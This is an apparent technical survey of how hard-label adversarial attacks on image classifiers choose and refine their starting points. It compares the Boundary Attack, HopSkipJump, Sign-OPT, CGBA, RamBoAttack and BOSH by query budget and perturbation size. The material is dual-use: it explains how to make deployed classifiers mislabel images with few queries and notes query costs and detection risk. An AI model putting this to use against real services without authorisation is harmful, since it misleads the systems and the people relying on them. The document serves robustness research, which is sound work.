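# Starting points for hard-label adversarial attacks, targeted and untargeted

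## Hard-label attacks and their first adversarial point

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In photographs, the change can be too faint to see. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes a network that correctly recognises a tiger cat but labels the same picture a bus after a slight, specific change to the pixel values.

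A hard-label attack, also called a decision-based attack, looks for adversarial inputs using only the top label the model returns for each submitted image. The attacker gets no score showing how close the image is to getting a different label. Most small changes leave the label as it was, so an attacker who begins with them learns almost nothing. Hard-label attacks therefore first find an input with an acceptable wrong label, however far it is from the original, and then move it closer. That first input is the starting point. The original, correctly classified image is the source image, and refinement is everything the attack does after the starting point to shrink the change.

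### What the attacker can see

An image classifier takes n pixel values, scaled here to between 0 and 1, and computes a score for each class. The label is the class with the highest score. For CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, n is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and whose images researchers often scale to 224 × 224, n is 150,528. Each image is a point in n-dimensional space, which the classifier divides into regions with different labels.

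The decision boundary separates inputs that succeed as attacks from those that don't. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, define it using a margin S. For an untargeted attack, S is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the original class. For a targeted attack, S is the score of the target class minus the highest score among the other classes. The attack succeeds when S is positive, and the boundary is the set of points where S equals zero.

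The threat model specifies how much of this the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has the whole network, including its weights, and can compute which way to push each pixel value. A score-based attacker sees the class scores and can estimate these directions by making small changes to the image and measuring the change in S. A hard-label attacker sees only whether S is positive. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, show that this turns the optimisation objective into a step function, flat almost everywhere with a jump at the boundary, so there is no slope to follow. Some attackers also have a surrogate model, which stands in for the attacked classifier and whose gradients they can compute, but the basic hard-label setting assumes they have none.

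Brendel and colleagues argued that the hard-label setting matters most for deployed systems, because those rarely expose their scores. Their threat model assumes that the attacker can query arbitrary inputs and already knows at least one perturbation, however large, that yields an acceptable label. The field thus began by assuming a starting point, which may be why the early papers discuss it in only a few sentences.

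Queries cost money, and Chen and colleagues also mention rate limits (1,800 requests a minute at Google's cloud vision service when they wrote) and the risk that a provider will treat a burst of near-identical images as fraud. Researchers therefore set a query budget, the number of inputs the attack may submit, which includes the queries used to find the starting point. Chen and colleagues allowed 25,000 per image. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports ImageNet results at budgets between 2,000 and 20,000.

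### Success, size and boundary distance

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only with one label, t, chosen in advance. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks*, cover both with one success indicator. Write x for the source image, y for its correct label and x′ for a candidate input:

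- Untargeted: Φ(x′) = 1 if the label of x′ differs from y, and 0 otherwise.
- Targeted: Φ(x′) = 1 if the label of x′ is t, and 0 otherwise.

Each query returns one value of Φ. Φ(x′) can be 1 even when the classifier labels x′ correctly. For example, if an attack aims to get a picture of a cat labelled "dog", an ordinary photograph of a dog, correctly labelled, already has Φ = 1. That photograph is a valid starting point, though it is very far from the cat picture.

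The attack must keep Φ = 1 while minimizing the perturbation size, the distance between x and x′. The two standard measures are the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value, and the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one pixel value. If all n pixel values shift by 0.1, the ℓ∞ size is 0.1 at any resolution, but the ℓ2 size is 0.1 × √n, or 5.5 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet at 224 × 224. ℓ2 figures from different datasets are therefore not directly comparable. Chen and colleagues report a median ℓ2 size of 0.56 for their untargeted attack on one CIFAR-10 model after 1,000 queries, an average change of less than 3 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

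Once a hard-label attack has a starting point, it can always return an image with Φ = 1, so that alone is not a useful measure of success. Papers instead report the share of source images for which the attack gets the perturbation below a fixed size within the query budget. Xu and colleagues set the ℓ2 threshold at √(0.001n), which is about 16.4 for 299 × 299 ImageNet images.

The last definition is the boundary distance. Pick a direction d and walk from the source image along it. The boundary distance g(d) is how far one must go before the label becomes acceptable:

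g(d) = the smallest λ > 0 for which Φ(x + λ·d/‖d‖) = 1

If the label never becomes acceptable along d, g(d) is infinite. Cheng and colleagues built their attack, OPT, on this quantity because it is usually continuous even though the label is not. In one of their toy examples, a classifier on the plane gives label 1 to points outside a circle of squared radius 0.4 and label 0 to points inside. If the source image is at (0.3, 0), the boundary is 0.33 away to the right and 0.93 away to the left, and g(d) grows smoothly between those values as the direction turns from right to left. An attacker can therefore improve a direction by turning it slightly, which is impossible with the label alone.

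Attacks in the ℓ∞ norm often use only sign directions, which are lists of +1s and −1s that move every pixel value up or down by the same amount. For such a direction d, *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) defines g(d) as the smallest r at which x + r·d has a wrong label. This r is also the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation, so d needs no rescaling.

A starting image and a starting direction are nearly equivalent. An image x₀ with an acceptable label gives the direction x₀ − x, along which the ℓ2 distance to the boundary is at most ‖x₀ − x‖. If g(d) is finite for a direction d, the point where the walk along d meets the boundary can serve as the starting image.

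### From the starting point to the boundary

The starting point often lies deep inside the region with the acceptable label, farther from the source image than it needs to be, so the attacker uses binary search to move it closer. The search runs along the line between the source image (the near end, where Φ = 0) and the starting point (the far end, where Φ = 1). At each step the attacker queries the midpoint, which replaces the far end if its label is acceptable and the near end otherwise. When the two ends are closer together than some tolerance, the search returns the far end, which still has Φ = 1.

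Suppose the starting point is at an ℓ2 distance of 85 and the tolerance is 0.01. A distance of that order is realistic for targeted attacks on ImageNet. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the Boundary Attack and OPT still had median distances of 87 and 84 after 1,000 queries. Each query halves the interval, so it shrinks from 85 to 42.5 after the first query, 21.25 after the second, and 0.083 after the tenth. After k queries the interval is 85/2ᵏ, so the search needs log₂(85/0.01) ≈ 13.05 queries. Thirteen queries leave an interval of 0.0104, slightly above the tolerance, so a strict stopping rule requires a fourteenth. Doubling the starting distance would add only one query.

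Chen and colleagues' HopSkipJump uses a much finer tolerance. In the ℓ2 case, its binary search stops when the interval has shrunk to n^(−3/2) of its initial length, which takes 26 halvings for a 224 × 224 ImageNet image. This is still few queries compared with the 100 that the attack uses for one estimate in its first round of refinement. In the ℓ∞ case, HopSkipJump clips each pixel value to a band around its value in the source image and runs the binary search on the width of the band, rather than along a straight line.

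Binary search can miss the nearest crossing of the boundary. Suppose that, along the line of length 85, the label is acceptable to the attacker only between 20 and 30 and from 50 onwards. The first midpoint, 42.5, has Φ = 0, so the search discards everything nearer and settles at 50, although the true boundary distance is 20. Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019) warn in a footnote to *Sign-OPT* that binary search alone works only in a small local region. For a new direction, OPT and the later Sign-OPT start with a coarse search, stepping outwards from the source image at fixed intervals until the label changes, and then run a binary search within the last interval. With steps of length 1, the coarse search in this example would take 20 queries to reach the first crossing, and the binary search would take 7 more to locate it to within 0.01. That is about twice as many queries as plain binary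 search needs, for a boundary point less than half as far away. Larger steps would take fewer queries but can jump over a thin acceptable region.

### The usual starting points

| Attack | Untargeted start | Targeted start |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Random noise | Any image with the target label |
| HopSkipJump | Source image blended with random noise | Random image of the target class |
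| OPT, Sign-OPT | Random directions | Direction of a target-class image |
| RayS, ADBA | Sign direction of all +1s | RayS has no targeted version; ADBA's focus is untargeted |

The oldest method is to start from random noise. Brendel and colleagues, who introduced the Boundary Attack, draw every pixel value from a uniform distribution and redraw the image if the classifier gives it the source image's label. Pure noise is far from any photograph. For a 224 × 224 image, the typical ℓ2 distance works out to 112 if the source image is uniform mid-grey, and is higher if the source has strong darks and lights.

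HopSkipJump uses a milder version. It blends the source image with uniform noise and raises the weight of the noise until the label changes, so the result keeps some of the original picture. Chen and colleagues took this procedure from Foolbox, a software library of attacks in which it was the default start for the Boundary Attack too, and applied it to every untargeted attack they compared. (One sentence in their description of the algorithm has the untargeted and targeted starts the wrong way round. The account of the experiments has them right.)

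Methods that search over directions need an initial direction. In untargeted attacks, OPT and Sign-OPT usually draw several random directions and keep the best. The OPT paper also mentions pointing the first direction at an image of another class. This limits how far the coarse search has to go, because the label must have changed by the time the search reaches that image.

Wang and colleagues' ADBA starts with a sign direction of all +1s, as does RayS, the earlier ℓ∞ attack it builds on. This direction raises every pixel value equally. ADBA sets the initial strength to 1, and since pixel values cannot exceed 1, the first point is a blank white image whatever the source image was. The attack relies on the classifier giving this blank image a different label from the source, which is a safe assumption for most photographs.

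Targeted attacks can rarely start from noise, because the classifier may give it any of a thousand labels and the attacker needs a particular one. They start instead from a reference image, which the attacker already has and the classifier assigns to the target class. Brendel and colleagues accept any such image. Chen and colleagues pick the target class at random from the wrong labels, then an image of that class at random from the test set. Ma and colleagues always target the class numbered immediately after the correct one and pick only the image at random, from the validation set. For a fair comparison, they start Sign-OPT in the direction of a random target-class image.

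In their 2025 experiments, Xu and colleagues still begin each targeted attack from an image of the target class, and they use the same image for every method for a given target class. Sharing the starting image makes sense when comparing refinement methods because it removes one source of difference between them, but the shared image is often a poor starting point.

### How attacks refine the first point

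Each method refines a boundary point or a direction through small, local moves. The main families differ in how they choose the next move.

The Boundary Attack takes a random walk along the boundary. In each round, it takes a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the source image constant, then a small step towards the source image. It keeps the new point only if its label is still acceptable. The attack adjusts the sideways steps so that about half stay on the acceptable side, and it discards the rest. Chen and colleagues identify this waste as one cause of the attack's high query count.

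HopSkipJump estimates the boundary's normal, the direction pointing straight across the boundary into the acceptable region. It queries a batch of points close to the current boundary point and averages their displacements from it, reversing those where Φ = 0. It then jumps along that average, halving the jump until the label is acceptable, and returns to the boundary by binary search towards the source image. The Tangent Attack of Ma and colleagues keeps this estimate but changes where the jump lands.

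The remaining family searches over directions d to minimise g(d). OPT tilts the current direction slightly at random and measures how much g changes, which takes a binary search per tilt. Sign-OPT checks only whether g rises or falls, which takes one query per tilt. If the point at the old distance along the tilted direction has an acceptable label, g has fallen. RayS and ADBA search only sign directions, flipping the signs of whole blocks of pixel values and shrinking the blocks as the search proceeds.

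## How the starting point affects the final perturbation

Refinement works by small local moves, so the starting point can affect the final perturbation in two ways. First, a distant starting point leaves more distance to remove, and an attack that runs out of queries on the way returns a larger perturbation. More queries solve this problem. Second, a starting point can lie on a stretch of boundary whose nearest point is still far from the source image. Refinement converges to that point, and further queries do not reduce the perturbation. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) still describes the usual attack as the choice of an initial direction followed by iterative refinement, so current methods are open to both problems.

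### A flat boundary

The cost of distance is easiest to work out on a perfectly flat boundary. Suppose the boundary lies at distance δ from the source image and everything beyond it has an acceptable label. Let w be the boundary's normal, scaled to length 1. Take any other direction d and write c for the cosine of the angle between d and w. A walk of length λ along d gets λc closer to the boundary, so it arrives when λc = δ. The boundary distance is therefore

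g(d) = δ/c, if c > 0.

If c is zero or negative, the walk runs parallel to the boundary or away from it, and g(d) is infinite. The best direction is w, with c = 1 and g(w) = δ.

A random direction does much worse. In n dimensions, the squared cosines of the angles between d and any n perpendicular axes add up to 1. If w is one of those axes and d is random, each squared cosine has the same average, so c² averages 1/n and |c| is typically about 1/√n. For a 224 × 224 colour image, n is 150,528 and √n is about 388, so d is typically within a sixth of a degree of perpendicular to w. With δ = 0.5, half of all random directions never reach the boundary, and a typical direction from the other half reaches it at a distance of 0.5 × 388 = 194. Only about one random direction in 3.5 million reaches it within a distance of 39.

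A distance of 194 also shows that real boundaries can't be flat all the way out. The valid images farthest from a uniform mid-grey image, those with every pixel value at 0 or 1, are 194 away from it. Most random directions would therefore leave the valid range before they met a flat boundary at that distance, yet random noise is a dependable start for untargeted attacks.

On a flat boundary, refinement cannot get stuck in a local minimum above δ. From any direction with c > 0, turning slightly towards w raises c and lowers g, until the direction reaches w. Every start that reaches the boundary can therefore lead to the same minimum, δ, and starts differ only in how many queries they need.

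How much they differ depends on the attack. One that turns its direction by small amounts needs more turns from a worse start. HopSkipJump instead estimates the normal, which on a flat boundary is the same everywhere, so a distant boundary point serves as well as a near one. Suppose the estimate averages B random displacements, reversed where necessary. If each coordinate of a displacement has standard deviation 1, the part along w averages √(2/π), or about 0.8, while the rest cancels down to a length of about √(n/B). When B is much smaller than n, the cosine between the estimate and w is about 0.8 × √(B/n). A walk from the source image along the estimate then meets the boundary at about

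δ × √(n/B) / 0.8 ≈ 243/√B.

This formula does not include the starting distance. It predicts a perturbation of 7.7 after 1,000 queries, 2.4 after 10,000 and 1.7 after 20,000. Reza, Rahmati and colleagues (*CGBA*, 2023) tested untargeted HopSkipJump on 1,000 ImageNet images with the ResNet-50 network and measured median perturbations of 13.4, 2.5 and 1.8 at those budgets. The match at the larger budgets is partly luck, because 0.5 is only a round guess at δ (the best attack in their tests reached a median of 0.59). The gap at 1,000 queries would be expected if the boundary is flat near the source image but not farther out.

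*A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2019) introduces qFool, an attack based on this local flatness. Its untargeted version finds a boundary point, estimates the normal there much as HopSkipJump does, and then moves from the source image along that estimate. Liu and colleagues write that a closer starting point generally gives a smaller final perturbation, so qFool starts another round from each new boundary point. On 250 ImageNet images with 10,000 queries each, it never needed more than four rounds and used most of its queries in the last one, so a distant start added only a few short rounds to these untargeted attacks. Liu and colleagues explain that the early rounds bring the boundary point closer to the source image, where the boundary is flatter and the estimated normal more accurate.

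### Distance on a limited budget

A distant starting point hurts targeted attacks more than untargeted ones. CGBA-H, the targeted attack of Reza and colleagues, starts at a boundary distance of around 85 when it searches toward a random image of the target class. When they started it from boundary points more than 30 units closer, it converged faster, even counting the roughly 110 extra queries needed to find a closer point.

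The value of that head start depends on the budget. These are the median perturbations of CGBA-H on ResNet-50 from ordinary random starts:

| Queries | Median ℓ2 perturbation |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 56.0 |
| 2,500 | 36.9 |
| 5,000 | 21.8 |
| 10,000 | 9.5 |
| 15,000 | 5.6 |
| 20,000 | 4.0 |

From an ordinary start, the attack needs about 1,000 queries to reduce the perturbation to 56. Starting at 55 saves roughly 1,000 queries, provided that the attack then progresses as it would have after reaching 55 from an ordinary start. For an attacker limited to 1,000 queries, this would lower the final perturbation from 56 to somewhere in the mid-40s. With 20,000 queries, the reduction would be about 0.3, since the last 5,000 queries remove only 1.6 in total.

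### Local minima

There could also be a second flat boundary behind the source image, so that one boundary lies at distance 1 to the right and the other at distance 3 to the left, with acceptable labels beyond both. Any direction that leans left meets the left boundary, and refinement turns it until it points straight at that boundary, at distance 3. This direction is a local minimum because every small turn from it increases the distance to the boundary. The attack therefore stops there, even though the right boundary allows a perturbation a third of the size.

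In this example, the starting distance doesn't show which direction will end with the smaller perturbation. A direction that leans right with c = 0.1 starts at a distance of 10 and ends at 1, while one that leans left with c = 0.9 starts at 3.3 and ends at 3.

Real classifiers can produce the same trap. A single boundary can curve so that it comes close to the source image in more than one place. Reza and colleagues found that curvature is higher in targeted attacks. The acceptable region can also be split into separate pieces, and an attack that keeps only points with Φ = 1 can't cross the gap between two pieces in small steps.

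The convergence proof for HopSkipJump does not rule out a final perturbation that depends on the starting point. Chen and colleagues assume a smooth boundary and exact gradients, and prove that with suitable step sizes the cosine between the perturbation and the boundary normal tends to 1. On a single flat boundary, a cosine of 1 means that the attack has found the smallest possible perturbation. With two boundaries, the cosine is also 1 at the closest point on the farther boundary, where the perturbation is larger than necessary. *EvolBA* (2024) also criticizes HopSkipJump for using only the local boundary, which may leave it in a local optimum, and adds that HopSkipJump's estimate of the normal can be wrong on plateaus and near local minima.

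Randomness inside the attack does not reliably get it out of a local minimum either. Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2021), in *RamBoAttack*, drew a curved boundary in the plane with a local minimum and ran three attacks on it 100,000 times each, always from the same starting point. The Boundary Attack and Sign-OPT never reached the closest boundary point, and HopSkipJump reached it in 2.5% of runs. They report that all three attacks can reach that point from a different starting point. They designed the curve to be difficult, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but can't show how often this happens with real classifiers.

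### How widely the final results spread

In *BOSH*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2019) ran the untargeted Sign-OPT attack on a trained network from about 400 random starts, all for the same image from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. After convergence, the ℓ2 perturbations ranged from 1.36 to 1.55, so the worst start gave a perturbation 14% larger than the best.

For comparison, they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, a white-box method that follows the network's gradients, from a similar number of random points. Its results lay between 1.41 and 1.47, a range about a third as wide as Sign-OPT's. Depending on the starting point, a Sign-OPT run could do better or worse than every Carlini–Wagner run.

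The same paper reports a much wider spread, from 0.5 to 1.5, for Sign-OPT attacks on a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. This threefold range should not be read as a figure for neural networks. The tree model's output changes in jumps as the input changes, and when Xiao and colleagues plotted a two-dimensional slice of its boundary, they found many local minima. They found only two in the corresponding slice for the MNIST network, and they had drawn that slice through the end points of two separate runs so that at least two would appear.

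Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference between the attacks to where each can move. A hard-label attack updates its solution only on the decision boundary. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the sum of the perturbation's size and a penalty for keeping the correct label. It can compute both terms at any point, so it can pass through the region where the label is still correct and reach a different part of the boundary.

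This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because the attacks also differ in whether they have access to gradients and perhaps in how far apart their starts were. Elsewhere in the paper, the Carlini–Wagner attack starts from random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.3 of the source image, whereas Sign-OPT's random directions can point anywhere. If the 400 points were chosen the same way, the Carlini–Wagner range is narrow partly because its starts were close together.

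One image is also weak evidence for a general claim about hard-label attacks, but a broader test in the same paper supports the claim. Over 100 MNIST images, the average perturbation fell from 1.07 with one random start per image to 0.91 with the best of 100. So on this easy dataset, using the best of 100 starts typically gives a perturbation about 15% smaller than a single converged run does.

### Whether a closer target image gives a better result

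If local minima matter, the target-class image nearest to the source image may not be the best starting point. Liu and colleagues examined this by running the targeted version of qFool on one school bus image from nine target images, three from each of three classes, with about 100,000 queries per attack. The table gives the distance from the source image to each target image and, in the same order, the final error (the mean squared change per pixel value, in units of 0.0001).

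| Target class | Distance to target image | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| French loaf | 0.159, 0.180, 0.182 | 5.27, 7.90, 5.79 |
| Golden retriever | 0.122, 0.192, 0.211 | 3.09, 7.07, 3.08 |
| Sunflower | 0.126, 0.155, 0.200 | 7.06, 8.91, 3.60 |

The most distant sunflower starting image gave about half the final error of the nearest one, while the nearest and most distant retriever images gave about the same error. Liu and colleagues conclude that the final error does not correlate positively with the initial distance. They suggest that two images with similar pixel values may still differ in the features the network uses to classify them.

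The correlation over the nine pairs is −0.18. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.75 to 0.55, so a moderately strong positive relationship remains possible. The main targeted experiment covered 250 source images but used only one target image for each, so it can't establish whether such a relationship exists.

The result also does not contradict Reza and colleagues' finding that closer starts help. Liu and colleagues measured the distance to the target image, but refinement begins where the line to that image crosses the boundary, which may be much nearer. They also allowed 100,000 queries, five times the largest budget in the table for CGBA-H. By then most of the disadvantage of a distant start should have disappeared, leaving mainly the effect of starting in a better or worse place.

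### Changing the starting image

Vo and colleagues tested the effect of the starting image directly and on a larger scale. To find failures, they first paired each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with each of its nine wrong classes and ran targeted attacks with 50,000 queries per pair. They called a pair a hard case if the final ℓ2 perturbation stayed at 0.9 or above. By comparison, HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT both reach median perturbations below 0.3 on this dataset with the same budget. In one hard case, where the attacks tried to get a car labelled as a dog, even 100,000 queries brought no improvement.

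They then took 100 hard cases for each attack, kept the source image and the target class, and replaced the starting image with ten others drawn at random from that class. The final perturbations of the Boundary Attack, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump varied strongly with the starting image. When they repeated the test on 100 cases that had not been hard, the attacks all did similarly well.

Choosing pairs on which an attack had failed exaggerates how much the starting image matters on average. The RamBoAttack paper therefore also reports the test on a balanced sample, with equal numbers of source images and target classes. The three older attacks still varied more than RamBoAttack, the paper's own method. So the starting image mattered beyond the hand-picked failures, but a minority of difficult pairs probably cause much of the variation.

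An attack can end with a large perturbation even when a smaller one exists for that pair. On CIFAR-10, RamBoAttack found smaller adversarial perturbations for most of the pairs that were hard for older attacks. It begins with ordinary refinement and, when progress stalls, switches to moving small square blocks of pixel values towards the source image, keeping each change that preserves the target label. This cut the number of hard cases to about a tenth at thresholds from 0.9 to 1.1, and to about half at 0.7.

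Comparing results at two query budgets helps to distinguish attacks trapped in a local minimum from attacks that are still improving. On the balanced CIFAR-10 sample, doubling the budget from 25,000 to 50,000 queries lowered HopSkipJump's mean perturbation by only 9%, from 0.507 to 0.460. The mean stayed well above the median of 0.273, which is consistent with a few attacks being stuck at large perturbations. On ImageNet, the same doubling lowered the mean by 40%, from 11.9 to 7.1, and the median by more than half. Many of the ImageNet attacks were evidently still improving at 25,000 queries, so a large perturbation at that point is weak evidence of a local minimum.

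A good starting image for one attack can be a bad one for another. Vo and colleagues compared two pictures of dogs as starting points for making a model classify an image of a car as a dog. The Boundary Attack got a smaller perturbation from the first picture, while Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump did better from the second. How good a starting image is therefore depends partly on the path the attack takes as it refines that image, which can't be determined by measuring the original and starting images alone. Vo and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no effective way to identify a good starting image before an attack, and they warned that finding one by trial and error uses queries and raises the risk of detection.

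## Trying several starting points and keeping the best

An attacker who can't recognise a good starting point in advance can collect several and choose between them. Comparing their distances from the original image takes almost no queries. With about a hundred queries, the attacker can find the decision boundary in the direction of each candidate and start where it is nearest. With a very large query budget, the attacker can refine many starts part of the way, drop those that lag behind and continue with the rest.

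### The closest reference image

*Copy and Paste* (Diehl, Brunner and Knoll, 2019) describes the simplest version, in which the attacker searches a large dataset for images of the target class and picks the one nearest to the source image. The attacker computes the distances offline, so needs only one query, to check that the classifier gives the chosen image the target label.

Diehl and colleagues used the closest image as the baseline start for targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a random target class, against an Inception-v3 classifier. The attack was a version of the Boundary Attack biased towards smooth, low-frequency changes. An attack succeeded once the ℓ2 perturbation fell below 25.89, which is equivalent to shifting every pixel value by 0.05 at 299 × 299. From the closest image, 9% of attacks succeeded within 1,000 queries, 46% within 5,000 and 80% within 15,000.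 The median was 5,485 queries, compared with 1,541 when the attack started from source images with patches of target-class images pasted in. They did not run the attack from random reference images, so these figures don't show how many queries are saved by starting from the closest image instead of a random one.

Liu and colleagues ran nine attacks on a school bus image, using three target classes. Starting from the closest image in each class would have given a mean final error of 5.14, 11% lower than the 5.75 for a random pick. With only three classes, the difference could easily be chance.

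Refinement starts at the boundary, so the closest image may not give the closest starting point. Suppose image A is at a distance of 100 and the label changes to the target class 90% of the way there, while image B is at a distance of 130 and the label changes halfway. An attacker who chooses by image distance picks A and starts at a distance of 90, when starting from B would have given a distance of 65.

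Image distance also favours low-contrast pictures, whatever they show. Write m for a uniform mid-grey image. The squared distance between the source image x and a reference image x₀ is

‖x − m‖² + ‖x₀ − m‖² − 2(x − m)·(x₀ − m).

The first term is the same for every candidate. If the photographs have little in common, the last term is small, and the closest image is the one nearest to plain grey. The boundary in that image's direction may still be far away.

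### The shortest of K boundary distances

Measuring the boundary distance along each candidate direction avoids this guesswork. In 2019, Cheng and colleagues started their untargeted Sign-OPT attacks by measuring this distance along 100 random directions and keeping the one with the shortest distance. For targeted attacks, they used the directions towards 100 training images of the target class.

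Random directions differ little as starting points. On the flat boundary of the previous section, the largest cosine among 100 random directions averages about 2.5/√n, so the best of them meets the boundary at a distance of about 77, compared with 194 for a typical direction. Trying 10,000 directions would only reduce the best distance to about 50.

Targeted attacks have a better pool to draw from, because every direction towards a reference image is certain to reach the target class. Reza and colleagues use this in the initialisation they designed for CGBA:

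1. Pick K random images of the target class and convert each into a direction from the source image, d₁ to d_K, scaled to length 1.
2. Find the boundary distance along d₁ and call it r.
3. For the next direction dᵢ, query the single point x + r·dᵢ.
4. If the point does not have the target label, drop dᵢ. If it does, run a binary search between the source image and that point, and replace r with the shorter distance found.
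5. After the last direction, return the boundary point at distance r.

Suppose the first direction gives r = 85. If the second direction does not have the target label at 85, it is discarded after one query. If the third does, a binary search might find its boundary at 70, and later candidates must then have the target label at 70 to be considered.

The closer starts described in the previous section came from this procedure with K = 50. On ImageNet, K = 1 gives a perturbation of around 85 with about 20 queries, and K = 50 lowers it by more than 30 with about 110 more queries. Binary searches along all 49 additional directions would have taken 980 queries at 20 each, so the one-query test in step 3 reduces the additional queries by almost nine tenths.

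The size of the saving follows from how rarely a new candidate beats all the earlier ones. With the images in random order, the i-th direction is the best so far with probability 1/i. The expected number of improvements after the first direction is therefore

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50 ≈ 3.5.

Assuming each improvement needs a binary search of 18 queries, the expected number of extra queries is 49 + 3.5 × 18 = 112. Reza and colleagues do not give this breakdown, but it agrees with their pseudocode, which makes one query per new direction and runs a binary search only if that query returns the target label. At 20 queries per search, the total would be 119, still close to the reported figure.

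By the same reasoning, each further candidate takes little more than one query but is less likely to improve on the rest. Going from 50 to 100 candidates would take about 62 more queries and produce 0.7 improvements on average. The number of queries also depends on the order of the candidates. If each of 50 candidates beat the one before it, all 49 after the first would need a binary search. An attacker could try the closest images first without using any queries to sort them. If their boundaries tend to be nearer, r falls early and fewer of the later candidates pass the test.

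The one-query test's only possible mistake is to reject a direction whose boundary distance is less than r. A candidate that passes has the target label at distance r, so its boundary distance can't be more than r. A candidate that fails may still have a nearer crossing, which plain binary search can miss too. If the label is acceptable between 20 and 30 and from 50 onwards, as in the earlier example, a query at r = 40 falls in the gap and the attack drops a direction whose boundary distance is 20. The coarse search of Cheng and colleagues would usually prevent this, but it takes many more queries per direction.

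Some attacks use the same test during refinement. In its "fast check," *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) queries each modified direction at the best distance so far and skips the binary search if the classifier still gives the correct label. Sign-OPT makes a similar query but uses both positive and negative answers to estimate how to change the direction. *GuidedRay* (2026), a targeted attack, generates its first directions from varied reference images and passes the best distance so far into each search during refinement.

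Boundary distance is also used to choose among starting points other than reference images. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* combines binary search and line search to pick the candidate direction with the shortest boundary distance. According to the paper, this is because no single starting direction is best against every unknown defence, such as adversarial training (training a network on adversarial examples).

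### How CGBA converges from the better start

Reza and colleagues compared K = 1 with K = 50 for both versions of their attack, CGBA and CGBA-H. CGBA estimates the boundary's normal at the current point, then follows a semicircle from that point towards the source image until it finds a new crossing. Every point on the semicircle is at least as close to the source image as the current point, so the perturbation can't grow. CGBA-H uses the same semicircle but first looks for a point with the target label, halving the angle from the current direction until it finds one. It then runs a binary search along the straight line from there to the source image. This suits targeted attacks, where the region with the target label is often narrow.

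CGBA, like CGBA-H, converged faster from the K = 50 start. Reza and colleagues also found similar improvements on VGG-16, ResNet-101 and a vision transformer. They suggest that other targeted attacks could use the procedure too. In their main comparison, however, all methods share the same random start.

CGBA probably has more to gain than CGBA-H, because it makes slower progress from a distant point. These are their median targeted perturbations on ResNet-50 from random starts:

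| Queries | CGBA | CGBA-H |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 79.0 | 56.0 |
| 2,500 | 63.6 | 36.9 |
| 5,000 | 41.7 | 21.8 |
| 10,000 | 17.3 | 9.5 |
| 20,000 | 5.4 | 4.0 |

By interpolation, CGBA takes about 3,500 queries to reach 55, and CGBA-H takes slightly more than 1,000. The K = 50 start reaches 55 after about 130 queries. If each attack then continued as it does from a random start, the K = 50 start would save CGBA over three times as many queries as it would save CGBA-H.

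Reza and colleagues describe the benefit as faster convergence rather than a better final result. Their experiment does not show whether the direction with the shortest distance to the boundary also avoids poor local minima more often than a random direction.

### Refining many starts and dropping the worst

A more expensive approach is to let refinement itself show which starts are promising. BOSH, the method of Xiao and colleagues, takes its name from Bayesian optimisation and successive halving. It is a wrapper around an existing attack such as Sign-OPT. It begins with a pool of random directions, 30 in the main experiments, and repeats four steps:

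1. Run the existing attack on every direction in the pool for a fixed interval.
2. Record the directions visited on the way, with their boundary distances.
3. Drop the half of the pool with the longest boundary distances.
4. Add new directions similar to the best ones recorded so far.

The interval grows each round, by a factor of 1.4 on MNIST, so the attack refines the surviving directions for longer and longer.

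Steps 1 and 3 alone are successive halving, a technique for tuning machine-learning settings. A pool of 30 shrinks to 15, then to 7 or 8, and so on until one direction is left, and only that one gets a full run. Averaged over the images, the weaker half of the pool uses no more queries than the first interval.

Step 4 is the Bayesian optimisation. It uses a method called the Tree Parzen Estimator, which splits all recorded directions into the best 20% and the remaining 80% by boundary distance. For each group it builds a kernel density estimate, a smooth function made by placing a small bump at every recorded direction and adding the bumps up. Write a(u) for the density of the good group at a direction u, and b(u) for the density of the rest. The estimated probability that u belongs to the good group is

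0.2·a(u) / (0.2·a(u) + 0.8·b(u)).

This is 20% where the two densities are equal, 50% where a is four times b, and 80% where a is sixteen times b. The expected improvement from trying u is proportional to it. For each new direction, BOSH therefore draws 100 samples from the good group's density and should keep the one with the highest ratio a/b. (In their main text and pseudocode, Xiao and colleagues keep the lowest ratio, but the proof in their appendix requires the highest.)

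Sampling from a sum of bumps means picking one of the good directions at random and perturbing it by about the width of a bump, so the new members of the pool are variations on directions that refinement has already improved. Xiao and colleagues chose this estimator over the more common Gaussian process because the computation it needs grows linearly, rather than cubically, with the number of recorded directions. They also found that Bayesian optimisation alone converged less well than gradient-based attacks in so many dimensions, so they left most of the optimisation to the existing attack.

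### What BOSH gained and what it cost

Xiao and colleagues tested each part of the method on 100 MNIST images with the untargeted Sign-OPT attack. The threshold for success was an ℓ2 perturbation of 1.0.

| Method | Starts | Mean ℓ2 | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent full runs | 1 | 1.07 | 49% | 25,456 |
| Independent full runs | 30 | 0.98 | 57% | 771,283 |
| Independent full runs | 100 | 0.91 | 65% | 2,567,382 |
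| Successive halving only | 30 | 0.99 | 55% | 161,183 |
| BOSH | 30 | 0.91 | 67% | 252,014 |
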